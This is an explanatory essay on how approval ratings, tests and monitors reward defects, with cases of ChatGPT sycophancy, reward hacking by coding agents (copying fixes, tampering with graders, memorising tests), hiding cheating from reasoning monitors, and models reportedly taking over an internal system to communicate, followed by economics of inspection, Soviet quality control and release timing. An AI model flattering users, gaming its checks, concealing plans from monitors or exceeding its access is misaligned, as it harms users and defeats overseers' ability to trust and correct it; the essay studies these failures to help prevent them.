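Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The April update, HH, was available for only a few days, so the count doesn't measure how many people it harmed. One of those who died, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and he died in April.

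Individual conversations are enough to show that the chatbot gave defective and dangerous answers. The count is weak evidence of how often such crises happen, because it includes only the cases reporters found, and the real number may be much higher. It also can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and some people in any group that large will have a crisis in any given week.

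OpenAI later examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This is a better guide to frequency, but like the earlier evidence, it doesn't show whether the chatbot caused the symptoms. OpenAI also made the estimate after releasing GPT-5, a less validating model, so it doesn't describe the users of HH or GG.

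An A/B test could show whether a new version causes crises by comparing their rate in randomly chosen groups of users. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress in the spring of 2025, so its test of HH could not have revealed a difference. If 0.07% of users normally show such signs, a test would also need about 2.3 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 0.077%.

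OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 ChatGPT users before the update. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more often.

### Whether people prefer flattery

Controlled experiments give clearer evidence of milder effects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

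In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who got the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Two further experiments with invented conflicts gave similar results, whether the responses sounded warm or machine-like and whether participants thought an AI or a human had written them.

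The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation. Nobody independent judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people may have been right to feel more confident. The experiment also had no neutral AI for comparison, so participants may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed flattery.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) offers some support for that explanation. In its two user studies, participants rated an objective AI at 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for a highly sycophantic one. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly differently from an ordinary AI. A company might therefore lose approval by making its model more objective without gaining any by making it more flattering. Conversations with the objective AI were no shorter, averaging 3.57 exchanges compared with 3.28 for the highly sycophantic one.

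In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose which to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Wanting to continue a conversation is therefore different from thinking its advice is good, and a thumbs-up doesn't show which the user meant.

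Flattery can also mislead people without any false statement. Suppose a user is looking for the rule behind some number sequences. She thinks the numbers must be even and rising, but they only have to rise. An AI that picks examples to suit her guess might offer 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 10, 12. Both fit the true rule, so neither is false. But if she assumes the examples are random, they look like strong evidence for her guess, because under the true rule three random numbers would all be even only one time in eight. If she starts out 50% confident, the first example should raise her confidence to 89% and the second to 98%, although she has learned nothing about whether odd numbers are allowed.

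*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and tests it in an experiment. Among the 105 people who used a GPT model with its default behaviour, confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds, a small effect that varied widely between people. Random examples that contradicted users' expectations did more to correct users.

Rewarding approval does not necessarily make each generation of models more sycophantic than the last. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) used a language model to rate agreement and flattery in a range of models, and found no substantial upward trend. OpenAI's GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, but some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let users choose a friendlier personality.

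### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, a harmless case of the same mechanism, came from the reward for a "Nerdy" personality, not from users' ratings. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the habit. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so these mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the setting as without it.

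OpenAI compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with these creatures higher. Restricting a reward to one setting does not guarantee that its effects will stay there. This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

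The habit also continued after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the mentions. A slight tendency to agree would have been much harder to notice than the goblins were.

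### Using approval without rewarding flattery

Approval data is still worth collecting because users notice faults that tests miss, such as an unhelpful tone or an answer to the wrong question. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that users whose first-day share of thumbs-down ratings was ten points higher had 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week. Free-text complaints can be more informative than a count of thumbs. ChatGPT's users complained about the April update almost immediately, after the approval ratings had failed to reveal the problem.

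Approval can also predict how users will respond to a new model. Across ten versions, scores from Han and colleagues' reward model correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions. But they had not trained those versions directly on hearts, and the correlation may not hold for models trained that way. The correlation also doesn't show that hearts measure quality.

Some companies use approval to investigate or select outputs, but not in RL. Meta did a version of this with its social chatbots, according to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026). Its developers tried several kinds of user reaction but kept only two, thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation. They used these to choose training examples, and describe using them in RL as an open problem. Selection optimizes for approval less strongly than RL does, but a model that imitates the best-liked answers still learns what made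 people like them.

If a designer does use approval in RL, several checks can reduce the risk:

- **Try several weights.** Han and colleagues saw no repetitive goodbyes at a weight of 0.1. But the share of responses containing "bye" had already nearly tripled, so reading samples is not enough. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, though they did not test this.
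- **Compare what the score accepts and rejects.** *CharacterFlywheel* describes checks for features such as length, emoji and stock phrases that are more common in the preferred answers. OpenAI's comparison exposed the goblins in the same way. This works only for features that someone has thought to measure.
- **Ask about the defect directly.** In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated chatbots specifically for sycophancy could easily tell highly sycophantic ones from less sycophantic ones. The same people might still enjoy the flattery, so a designer should record both judgments. Subtler flattery may be harder to recognise.
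- **Change the user's stated opinion.** OpenAI's published rules for its models say that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. An auditor can ask the same question with opposite opinions attached and check whether the facts change.
- **Retest the raters during training.** Wen and colleagues' judges became less accurate because the outputs changed. A designer can mix answers with known errors from the latest model into the rating queue and measure how many the raters accept.

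OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if it means asking people weeks later whether the advice turned out well. Measuring how often they return would not be enough, because users returned more often to HH.

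## Repairing the score and inspecting what it accepts

A designer who finds that a score rewards defects can change which outputs the score accepts, or keep the score and inspect some of the accepted outputs. The table lists the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Repair | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or hidden tests | They can run on every output | They catch only the kinds of defect that somebody thought to test for |
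| Several unlike checks | One check may catch what another misses | Checks can share a blind spot, and each adds false rejections |
| Random inspection by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the score | An inspector can notice defects that nobody expected | The penalty is too small, or producers evade the inspector |
| Holding back pay until defects have had time to show | Real use reveals defects that inspection misses | Workers leave, and some defects appear too late |
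| A veto for qualitative findings | It covers faults that nobody can score | Good numbers put pressure on whoever holds the veto |

Asking a model not to exploit the score is easy but may not help. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. It was 95% when the instructions asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

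### Stronger and hidden tests

The narrowest repair is a rule against one known shortcut. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast programs for graphics chips that replace slower reference programs written with the PyTorch library. In early experiments, small models often copied the reference program. They seldom wrote a correct program of their own, so the copies were likely to be the only answers that earned a reward, and training strongly reinforced them.

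The researchers switched to a more capable starting model, but it found a subtler shortcut. When a task required combining several operations, the model combined the easy ones and left the slow one in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's ready-made operations. This rule is easy to enforce, but it would also reject a sound program in which using one of those operations was justified.

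New tests can close more loopholes if they work. Rajan used a language model to write new tests for 11 weak SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model judge that only read the tests classified 10 of the tasks as repaired. When Rajan threw out every test that the correct solution failed, only 3 repairs were left. Letting the model try again raised the number to 9. This figure still depends partly on the judge, because the procedure ran each new test on the correct solution but not on the wrong patch the test was meant to catch.

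Dropping a faulty task sometimes takes less work than repairing it. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models used an AI judge to remove tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match them. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two benchmarks and similar results on a third. Faulty tasks were much more common among those the model never solved, so an unsolved task may be faulty rather than just hard.

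Hidden tests are harder to exploit because the producer can't see them, and they find more defects when they differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests checked combinations of features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups one at a time, but a single hidden test could need all three.

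The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the hidden tests. Claude Code's pass rate, for example, was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so this trend can't predict the gap on a particular task. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse.

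Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that honestly builds each feature and then fails to connect them produces the same kind of gap, and in both cases the user gets software that doesn't work. Stronger models had smaller gaps, which suggests that lack of skill accounts for some of the gap.

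A designer who uses hidden tests to choose the best of many versions is also rewarding versions for passing those tests, and needs another set to measure the winner. Before strengthening weak tests, it helps to check whether they do any damage, since training on hardened tests made almost no difference in Zhang's experiment.

### Checks that fail in different ways

Suppose two checks each accept 20% of defective outputs. If their errors are independent and an output has to pass both, only 4% of defective outputs get through. If both checks miss the same defects, the rate is still 20%. Adding a second check can also mean rejecting more sound outputs. If each check independently rejects 5% of them, together they reject nearly 10%.

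Requiring an output to pass every check is safer than averaging the scores, because in an average a high score on one check can make up for a failure on another, as approval made up for flattery in the GPT-4o example.

The Qwen team found that how well a check works can depend heavily on the kind of evidence it uses. When an AI judge scored web pages from their code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. A second judge reading the same code could have had the same weakness. The team tried a judge that also used recordings of the page in a live browser, where a program clicked, scrolled and filled in forms. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and the models did better on test tasks.

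### How much inspection is enough

Inspection can also reduce defects by making it unprofitable to pass them. Suppose a worker gains $b$ by passing a defect, inspection catches the defect with probability $q$, and the worker then loses $F$. The expected gain is $b - qF$, so honesty pays when

$$qF > b.$$

If $b$ is $10 and $q$ is 5%, the fine $F$ must exceed $200. If the employer also takes back the $10, $F$ only has to exceed $190.

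An inspector who overlooks half the defects has to examine 10% of the units to catch 5% of the defective ones. If inspectors also penalise 1% of sound units, honesty lowers the worker's risk of a penalty by only four percentage points, and $F$ must exceed $250. A careful worker would then lose $2.50 per unit on average, which the employer may have to make up in higher pay.

Penalties usually have a ceiling, because a worker can't pay more than she has and contracts or laws may set a lower limit. If the most she can lose is $50, inspection has to catch more than 20% of defects instead of 5%.

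A single maximum penalty, such as dismissal, also does little to stop someone who passes many defects. Suppose dismissal costs the worker $300, and an inspector checks her output at the end of the month with a 5% chance of catching each defect. Passing one defect earns her $10 at an expected cost of $15. Passing ten earns $100, but the chance of dismissal is 40% and the expected cost is $120. Passing twenty earns $200 at an expected cost of about $192. After that, each additional defect adds less to her expected cost than the $10 it earns.

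Inspectors must not have a stake in the score either. If they share the output bonus, they lose money by finding defects, and $q$ is likely to fall.

### Penalties during training

In RL, a penalty has no effect until the model produces the defect and the verifier catches it, whereas a worker can read about a $200 fine and avoid it. What the model learns from the penalty may also fail to carry over to other tasks. Rogero reports that Anthropic used RLHF on a model that had learned to hack its rewards and to misbehave in other ways. The bad behaviour disappeared from casual chats but continued in more complex tasks.

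Rare inspections with heavy penalties work poorly with GRPO. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a single penalised answer in a group of eight can't have an advantage below $-\sqrt{7}$, or about −2.65, however large the penalty. Suppose four of the eight answers use a shortcut that always passes and the other four are honest attempts, two of which succeed. Without inspection, the average advantage is about +0.58 for the shortcuts and −0.58 for the honest attempts. If inspection catches each shortcut 5% of the time, about 81% of such groups contain no penalty, and training still favours the shortcut on average. In this example, even an unlimited penalty can't reverse that unless inspection catches at least about 19% of the shortcuts.

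A program can inspect every output during training. The Qwen team did this to stop coding agents from looking up answers. The training tasks came from real software projects on GitHub, where the original fix was often still available. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team first removed links to online copies and other traces of later changes. As training continued, the agents tried to reconnect to GitHub or download the project's history. Cutting off the internet would have prevented legitimate work, such as installing packages, so the team instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a project and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

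The report says this "effectively eliminated" reward hacking, based on the team's own inspection of the agents' work, but it gives no rate. A rule that looks for particular words could also miss a command that hides them.

*The Verification Horizon* appeared about four months later. The team had cleaned the project histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still retrieved existing solutions in 4.3% of attempts in training runs with one of the team's models. These attempts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Attempts that tampered with the grading program passed 41.5% of the time. This suggests that the protections kept some shortcuts from helping agents pass, but not others, though agents may also have tampered more often when stuck on a hard task.

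The team then added a monitor that reviewed each attempt's commands, internet use and file changes, and reduced the reward when it found a known shortcut. The table compares models trained with and without the monitor. A pass is "clean" if the monitor found no shortcut.

| Benchmark | All passes: without monitor, with monitor | Clean passes: without monitor, with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8%, 65.7% | 36.5%, 65.0% |
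| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5%, 67.2% | 50.7%, 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0%, 50.4% | 33.4%, 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8%, 61.1% | 40.2%, 60.5% |

With the monitor, passes that used a known shortcut fell on average from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%. The ordinary pass rate was higher without the monitor on all three benchmarks, so anyone choosing between the two models by that rate would have picked the one that cheated more.

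The clean figures may be too high for the monitored model, because the team measured cheating with the same monitor it had used in training, and the model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognise. An output that passes by cheating isn't always defective. A patch copied from the original fix probably works, but the model will have nothing to copy when a user brings it a new problem.

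Another method, modifying the advantages used in training, reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that the hacking rate fell from 79.0% to 18.1% in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 75.2% to 16.0% in an 8-billion-parameter model. Both models also solved more programming problems.

Penalizing a model for cheating can teach it to hide the cheating. A monitor can search a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat, but Rogero warns that if the monitor's findings affect the reward, the model may stop revealing its plans and still cheat. It is therefore sensible to keep at least one monitor's findings out of the reward. Inoculation prompting avoids the penalty by allowing the shortcut in the training instructions. Khalifa and colleagues found that two models then took the shortcut almost every time in training but hardly ever once the instruction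 was removed. Rogero says the method still has gaps.

### Auditing the repaired score again

The Qwen team's first protections stopped working during a single training run, so an audit from before training can quickly go out of date. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, but the evidence for this is less clear. Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, and Rogero finds mixed results across studies on whether more capable models hack their rewards more often.

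A verifier's error rate can change even if nobody alters the verifier, as in the earlier shortcut example. Closing one route can also lead a model to find another. Rogero reports that OpenAI discovered in 2026 that its models had gained control of an internal software system, which they had first used to exchange messages. The company removed their access and fixed the weaknesses they had exploited, but within days the models had found a new way to communicate through the same system.

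The Qwen team updates its monitor after each training interval. An AI reviewer examines recent attempts, mainly those that passed or triggered the monitor, and the team adds any new shortcut that keeps appearing. This is a good way to find loopholes, but it can't show how common they are, because the sample isn't random. To measure that, a designer has to repeat the random-sample audit with a held-out test. SpecBench gives a reason to repeat the audit when tasks get longer, even if the model hasn't changed.

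### Soviet state acceptance

The Soviet Union tried independent inspection on a large scale in factories that it still rewarded for output. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained that fulfilling the annual plan came first, regardless of cost or quality. Managers could lose their posts for missing the plan but risked only a reprimand for letting quality slip.

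In January 1987, the Soviet government placed its own inspectors in about 1,500 enterprises. The system, called gospriemka ("state acceptance"), covered a fifth of industrial production and 60% of civilian machinery. When inspectors rejected products, workers and managers could lose their bonuses, a substantial part of their earnings. The CIA's *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), based mainly on Soviet newspapers, is the best available account of the first months.

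In January and February, the backlog of rejected goods averaged 10 to 20% of total production. Industrial output fell in those months, partly because of severe weather and transport problems. In the first half of the year, production of television sets was 10% lower than a year earlier, although the plan for 1987 called for a 4.1% increase. Tractor production fell by 5.5% instead of rising by 2%. Gorbachev said that workers at some plants had lost 20 to 30% of their wages. At a plant in Kazakhstan, employees refused to work after none of their truck scales passed inspection.

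Many of these workers could not have prevented the defects. A Communist Party journal blamed workers for only 20% of quality problems and management for the rest. Factories also depended on materials and parts from suppliers outside the inspection system. Fining people for defects they can't do anything about gives them no useful incentive.

Factories soon found ways around the inspectors. One delayed inspections until dark, when defects were harder to see. In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection went straight to shops and still counted as production. At least four factories called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then delivered what they made. A Soviet legal official said that no law covered managers who evaded inspection in this way. Without such a law, $F$ in the inspection condition is close to zero for evasion, so hiring stricter inspectors would not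 have been enough.

Reported rejections fell by 20% between the first and second quarters of 1987. Some of the improvement was real, because factories obtained measuring equipment and adopted better methods. But inspectors also faced threats and bribes, and officials granted "temporary" exemptions. Defective goods still passed. A television that a Moscow woman bought with the inspectors' stamp on it had legs of different lengths, and its screen went blank after an hour and a half. A Soviet statistical report, *Calling Bad Workmen By Name*, later recorded that inspectors had refused only 0.5% by value of the output submitted one September and 0.3% the following month. These figures are not directly comparable with the early backlog, and a lower rejection rate can mean either better goods or weaker inspection. The government would have needed independent checks on goods that had passed to tell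 which.

The output plan remained in force, which created pressure to relax inspection. Factories needed accepted goods to meet their targets and pay bonuses, and Gorbachev needed new machinery for his modernisation programme. The inspectors were independent of the factories but worked for a government that also wanted more output. The CIA could not tell whether Moscow had quietly eased the rules or opponents had forced it to. Officially, the inspection programme was still growing, with 727 more enterprises due to join in January 1988. The study covers only the first seven months and can't show how common evasion was, but it gives many examples of the output plan taking priority over inspection.

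### Holding back pay and allowing a veto

Holding back part of a worker's pay while the output is in use can make a penalty both more likely and easier to collect. Some defects that an inspector would miss show up in use, which raises $q$, and the employer already has the money. If half of all defects appear within six months, deterring a $10 gain requires a penalty of just over $20, compared with $200 when inspection catches 5%. A clawback has the same purpose, but the employer has to recover money the worker has already received.

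Delaying pay also has drawbacks. Workers who need the money now, or expect to leave, will value delayed pay less and may want higher wages in return. If several people worked on a product, withholding pay from all of them also punishes the careful ones. Workers lose no pay for defects that appear after the payment date, or for harm to people who never complain to the producer. A manager whose bonus depends on having few complaints also has a reason to discourage people from complaining.

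The closest equivalent in RL is to wait for evidence from real use and train the next model on it. A company could, for example, lower the reward for code that developers later had to undo. The evidence would arrive slowly, and by then users might already have moved to a newer model with different faults.

A veto can stop a release over a concern that no one has yet quantified. OpenAI adopted this principle after its April 2025 update. Vetoes cause delay, and sometimes a mistaken hunch blocks a sound release.

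Soviet inspectors could also refuse products, but one factory sent the same faulty scales back to an inspector four times in a day until he passed them. To resist such pressure, a company can require new evidence before anyone resubmits a rejected product. It can also name the person who may overrule the veto and make that person record the reason.

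## Deciding whether to release

After testing and repair, a product usually still has known defects, and the producer has to decide whether to ship it or keep working on it. The right decision can depend on whose costs the producer counts.

Suppose a software company could start selling a product today with 120 known defects. Another month of work would remove 80 of them. The delay would cost the company $100,000 in lost sales and users $60,000 in lost benefit. Each defect in the released product does $5,000 of harm. The company bears $500 of this, for example in refunds and support calls, and users and the public bear the other $4,500.

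By waiting, the company would save 80 × $500 = $40,000 and lose $100,000, so it ships. For society as a whole, waiting would prevent 80 × $5,000 = $400,000 of harm at a cost of $160,000, so waiting is better by $240,000. If the company bore a share $s$ of the harm, it would wait only if

$$s \times \$400{,}000 \ge \$100{,}000,$$

which means that $s$ must be at least 25%. In the example it is 10%.

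The $160,000 may overstate the cost to society, because some of the lost sales would go to competitors. This strengthens the case for waiting.

The company still shouldn't wait until every defect is gone. If a second month cost another $160,000 and removed two thirds of the remaining 40 known defects, it would prevent only about $135,000 of harm, so the company should ship after the first month.

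### When shipping early is better

The next table shows how much each side gains or loses if the company waits a month. The company bears a tenth of the harm throughout.

| Situation | Company | Users and public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −$60,000 | +$300,000 | +$240,000 |
| Each defect does $1,000 of harm | −$92,000 | +$12,000 | −$80,000 |
| Each defect does $500 of harm | −$96,000 | −$24,000 | −$120,000 |
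| Users would lose $400,000 by waiting | −$60,000 | −$40,000 | −$100,000 |
| Patches after release would prevent 75% of the harm | −$90,000 | +$30,000 | −$60,000 |

Early release is better for both sides if the defects are minor or users need the product urgently. If each defect does $1,000 of harm, early release is better in total, but it leaves users and the public $12,000 worse off than if the company had waited. The company gains enough to compensate them but has no reason to do so. Early release is better in total whenever each defect does less than $2,000 of harm, or whenever patches would prevent more than 60% of the harm in the original example.

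Combining users and the public in one column can hide a conflict between their interests. A bystander injured by a defect gets no benefit from early release, so an auditor should estimate the public's losses separately.

A company that paid for all the harm could also decide wrongly by waiting too long. Suppose the extra month would remove only 25 defects and prevent $125,000 of harm. The company would wait, because the delay would cost it only $100,000. But the delay would cost society $160,000, because users would also lose $60,000 of benefit, which the company doesn't count. In this example, the company's choice would always match society's only if it paid for 62.5% of the harm ($100,000 divided by $160,000).

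### Selling first and fixing later

Patches make early release more attractive. If recalling a faulty car costs $50, recalling 100,000 cars costs $5 million. A software patch might cost $50,000 to write and almost nothing to copy. The patch would then cost about $50 per customer if there are 1,000 customers, but only about 50 cents if there are 100,000.

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. The two choices reinforce each other, because a firm that invests more in patching can afford to release earlier. A larger market makes it more profitable to release a buggier product early and patch it later. The version published in 2006 under the same title compares this firm with a maker of physical goods that has similar costs, and finds that the software firm releases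 its product with more bugs but invests more in support after the sale.

In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. The delay example suggests that this happens because the monopolist counts its own lost sales while it waits but not everything that users lose. It can also bear much of the harm from bugs, even without paying refunds, if buyers know how buggy the product is and pay less for it. In the example, a firm that bears more than 62.5% of the harm waits too long, whereas one that bears 10% ships too soon.

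Arora and colleagues' 2003 paper also considers two competing firms. The firm whose product is worth more to customers always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but its customers get more value overall because they can use the product sooner and the firm invests more in patches.

Users benefit from this strategy only if the vendor fixes the product later. Purdue University's *Market Failure for Secure Software*, a set of lecture slides based partly on a book by David Rice, points out that a vendor can stop patching an old version to make customers buy a new one. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) notes that installing a patch can be expensive when it requires testing and downtime. A patch also can't undo past harm, such as a patient taking the wrong dose. Early release is therefore most likely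 to suit users when they get a lot of value from the first version, the effects of its faults are easy to reverse, and updates arrive quickly and cost little to install.

Cloud software seems to meet the last condition, because the vendor runs it and can update it for everyone. *Patching the Cloud*, another theoretical study, finds that a cloud vendor profits most by releasing earlier and with more defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves, and by patching a smaller proportion of those defects. This holds even though the cloud vendor bears a larger proportion of the cost of defects, which might seem to favor waiting under the 25% threshold. The threshold assumes that only the vendor's share of the harm changes, but a different business model can also change what a month's delay costs. If the company in the example bore 30% of the harm but lost $150,000 by waiting,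 it would still ship.

In the same model, a cloud vendor may leave fewer defects after patching than would be efficient for society, because removing defects has costs too. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that cloud software has too many defects.

Some vendors also release early so that users will find the bugs, which the Purdue slides list as one reason vendors test too little. But August and Niculescu (2013) modelled a firm whose customers report errors, and found that when customers report more of them, it is sometimes better to delay the release. Their model includes the cost of processing reports and the loss of customers' goodwill, both of which a firm could reduce by fixing bugs before release.

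### Why buyers do not correct the decision

In the original example, waiting is worth $300,000 to users and the public. If users received all of that benefit and could see that the later version had fewer defects, they would pay more for it. The company would need only an extra $60,000 to make the delay worthwhile. But buyers usually can't count a product's defects before buying it.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) applies the argument to security software, using the example of a used-car market with 100 good cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so at first they offer the average, $2,000. The owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price. Once buyers realise that only bad cars are for sale, the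 price drops to $1,000.

When quality varies continuously, the market can disappear. Suppose car owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at one and a half times as much as its owner does. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price falls to $750, the best of those cars leave the market too, and the average remaining car is worth about $563 to buyers. At any price, the average car for sale is worth less than that price to buyers, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

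A software producer that spends a month removing defects is in a similar position to someone selling a good used car. It pays the full cost of the work, but buyers who can't see the improvement will pay only what they expect an average product to be worth. Akerlof notes that the benefit of good quality then goes mostly to sellers as a group, because it raises the average.

The analogy has limits. A car owner knows whether the car is bad, but a software producer knows only the defects it has found and may even prefer not to look for more. Customers may also knowingly accept defects. In *Information Security and Externalities*, a 2007 post on his blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier argued that the market rewards extra features and timely release at the expense of quality. One reader replied that software written to safety-critical standards is rare because most customers don't mind taking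 the risk. Taking it is reasonable for a customer who knows the risk and bears it alone, but that doesn't justify harm to anyone else.

Independent certification could give buyers the information they lack, but whether it does depends on who pays the evaluator. Anderson compares the "Orange Book", an American scheme in which the government evaluated products it meant to use, with the later Common Criteria, in which vendors pay for the evaluation and can shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under the Common Criteria and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are likely to be worse than average, so this doesn't show how often such evaluations fail.

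### When reputation is enough

Sellers who want customers to come back have a reason to avoid defects that buyers can't see in advance. Akerlof describes several ways markets deal with uncertain quality. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future, and a company that sells new products under an old name risks the reputation of everything sold under that name.

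This can be enough to change the decision in the delay example, where waiting would leave the company $60,000 worse off. At $600 of future profit per customer, the company should wait if shipping now would drive away more than 100 customers it would otherwise keep.

Some evidence suggests that competition affects how vendors deal with defects. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors, and measured quality by how long each vendor took to issue a patch. They found evidence that competition had an effect both among direct rivals and among vendors in different markets that shared a flaw. In the discussion below Schneier's essay, another reader cited improvements in Microsoft's products as evidence that customers were already choosing more secure software. But patching speed measures what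 vendors do after release, and a vendor could patch known flaws quickly while still releasing software too early.

Reputation works best when customers buy often, can trace a failure to its cause and can easily switch to another seller. It is weaker when their files or other software tie them to one seller, and weaker still when the harm falls on people who were never customers.

A seller can also try to prove its quality. MIT lecture notes describe a "full disclosure principle" as roughly the inverse of the lemons problem. If disclosure is cheap and buyers can verify it, the seller with the fewest defects will publish its results. Buyers then lower their estimate of the rest, which gives the next-best seller a reason to publish too, and so on until only the worst stays silent. This depends on sellers being unable to choose which results they publish. A random-sample audit by someone the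 seller can't replace would be more convincing than a benchmark score.

### How a race shortens testing

Competition can improve quality in the long run, but it can also make another month of testing more expensive. Suppose the company in the delay example bears 30% of the harm. Without competition, it would wait, because waiting would save it $120,000 and cost it $100,000. Now suppose a rival has a similar product and faces the same choice. If only one company ships now, it permanently takes customers worth $120,000 from the other.

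The table shows the company's gain or loss compared with what happens if both ship now.

| | Rival ships now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Company ships now** | $0 | +$120,000 |
| **Company waits** | −$100,000 | +$20,000 |

Whatever the rival does, the company does better by shipping now. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both ship, although each would be $20,000 better off if both waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The companies could agree to wait, but each could gain another $100,000 by breaking the agreement.

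Waiting is worthwhile for a company in this race only if its share of the harm is at least 55%, instead of 25%. The race makes waiting more expensive for each company but no worse for society, because society loses nothing when customers move from one company to the other.

The decision to release depends heavily on how much a firm gains by shipping first. Anderson lists three features of software markets that increase this gain. A product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, the first copy is expensive to make while further copies cost very little, and customers find it expensive to switch. Together these often produce a market with one dominant firm. Anderson says this explains the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which he considers rational in many such markets.

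Rivals sometimes wait for each other instead of racing. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two firms entering a growing market, with different costs for the first firm and its imitator. The firms may race to be first, or each may hold back, hoping the other will go first. Holding back is more likely when demand is very uncertain. The firms' combined profits are highest when they do neither. The model is about when to enter a market, not about defects, but a software company might similarly wait to learn from its rival's mistakes.

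Releasing earlier can also be better if a monopolist would otherwise wait too long, as in Arora, Caulkins and Telang's model. Whether a race does harm therefore depends on how much of the cost of defects the competing firms bear.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

AI developers have publicly discussed how competition affects these decisions. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped this promise in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

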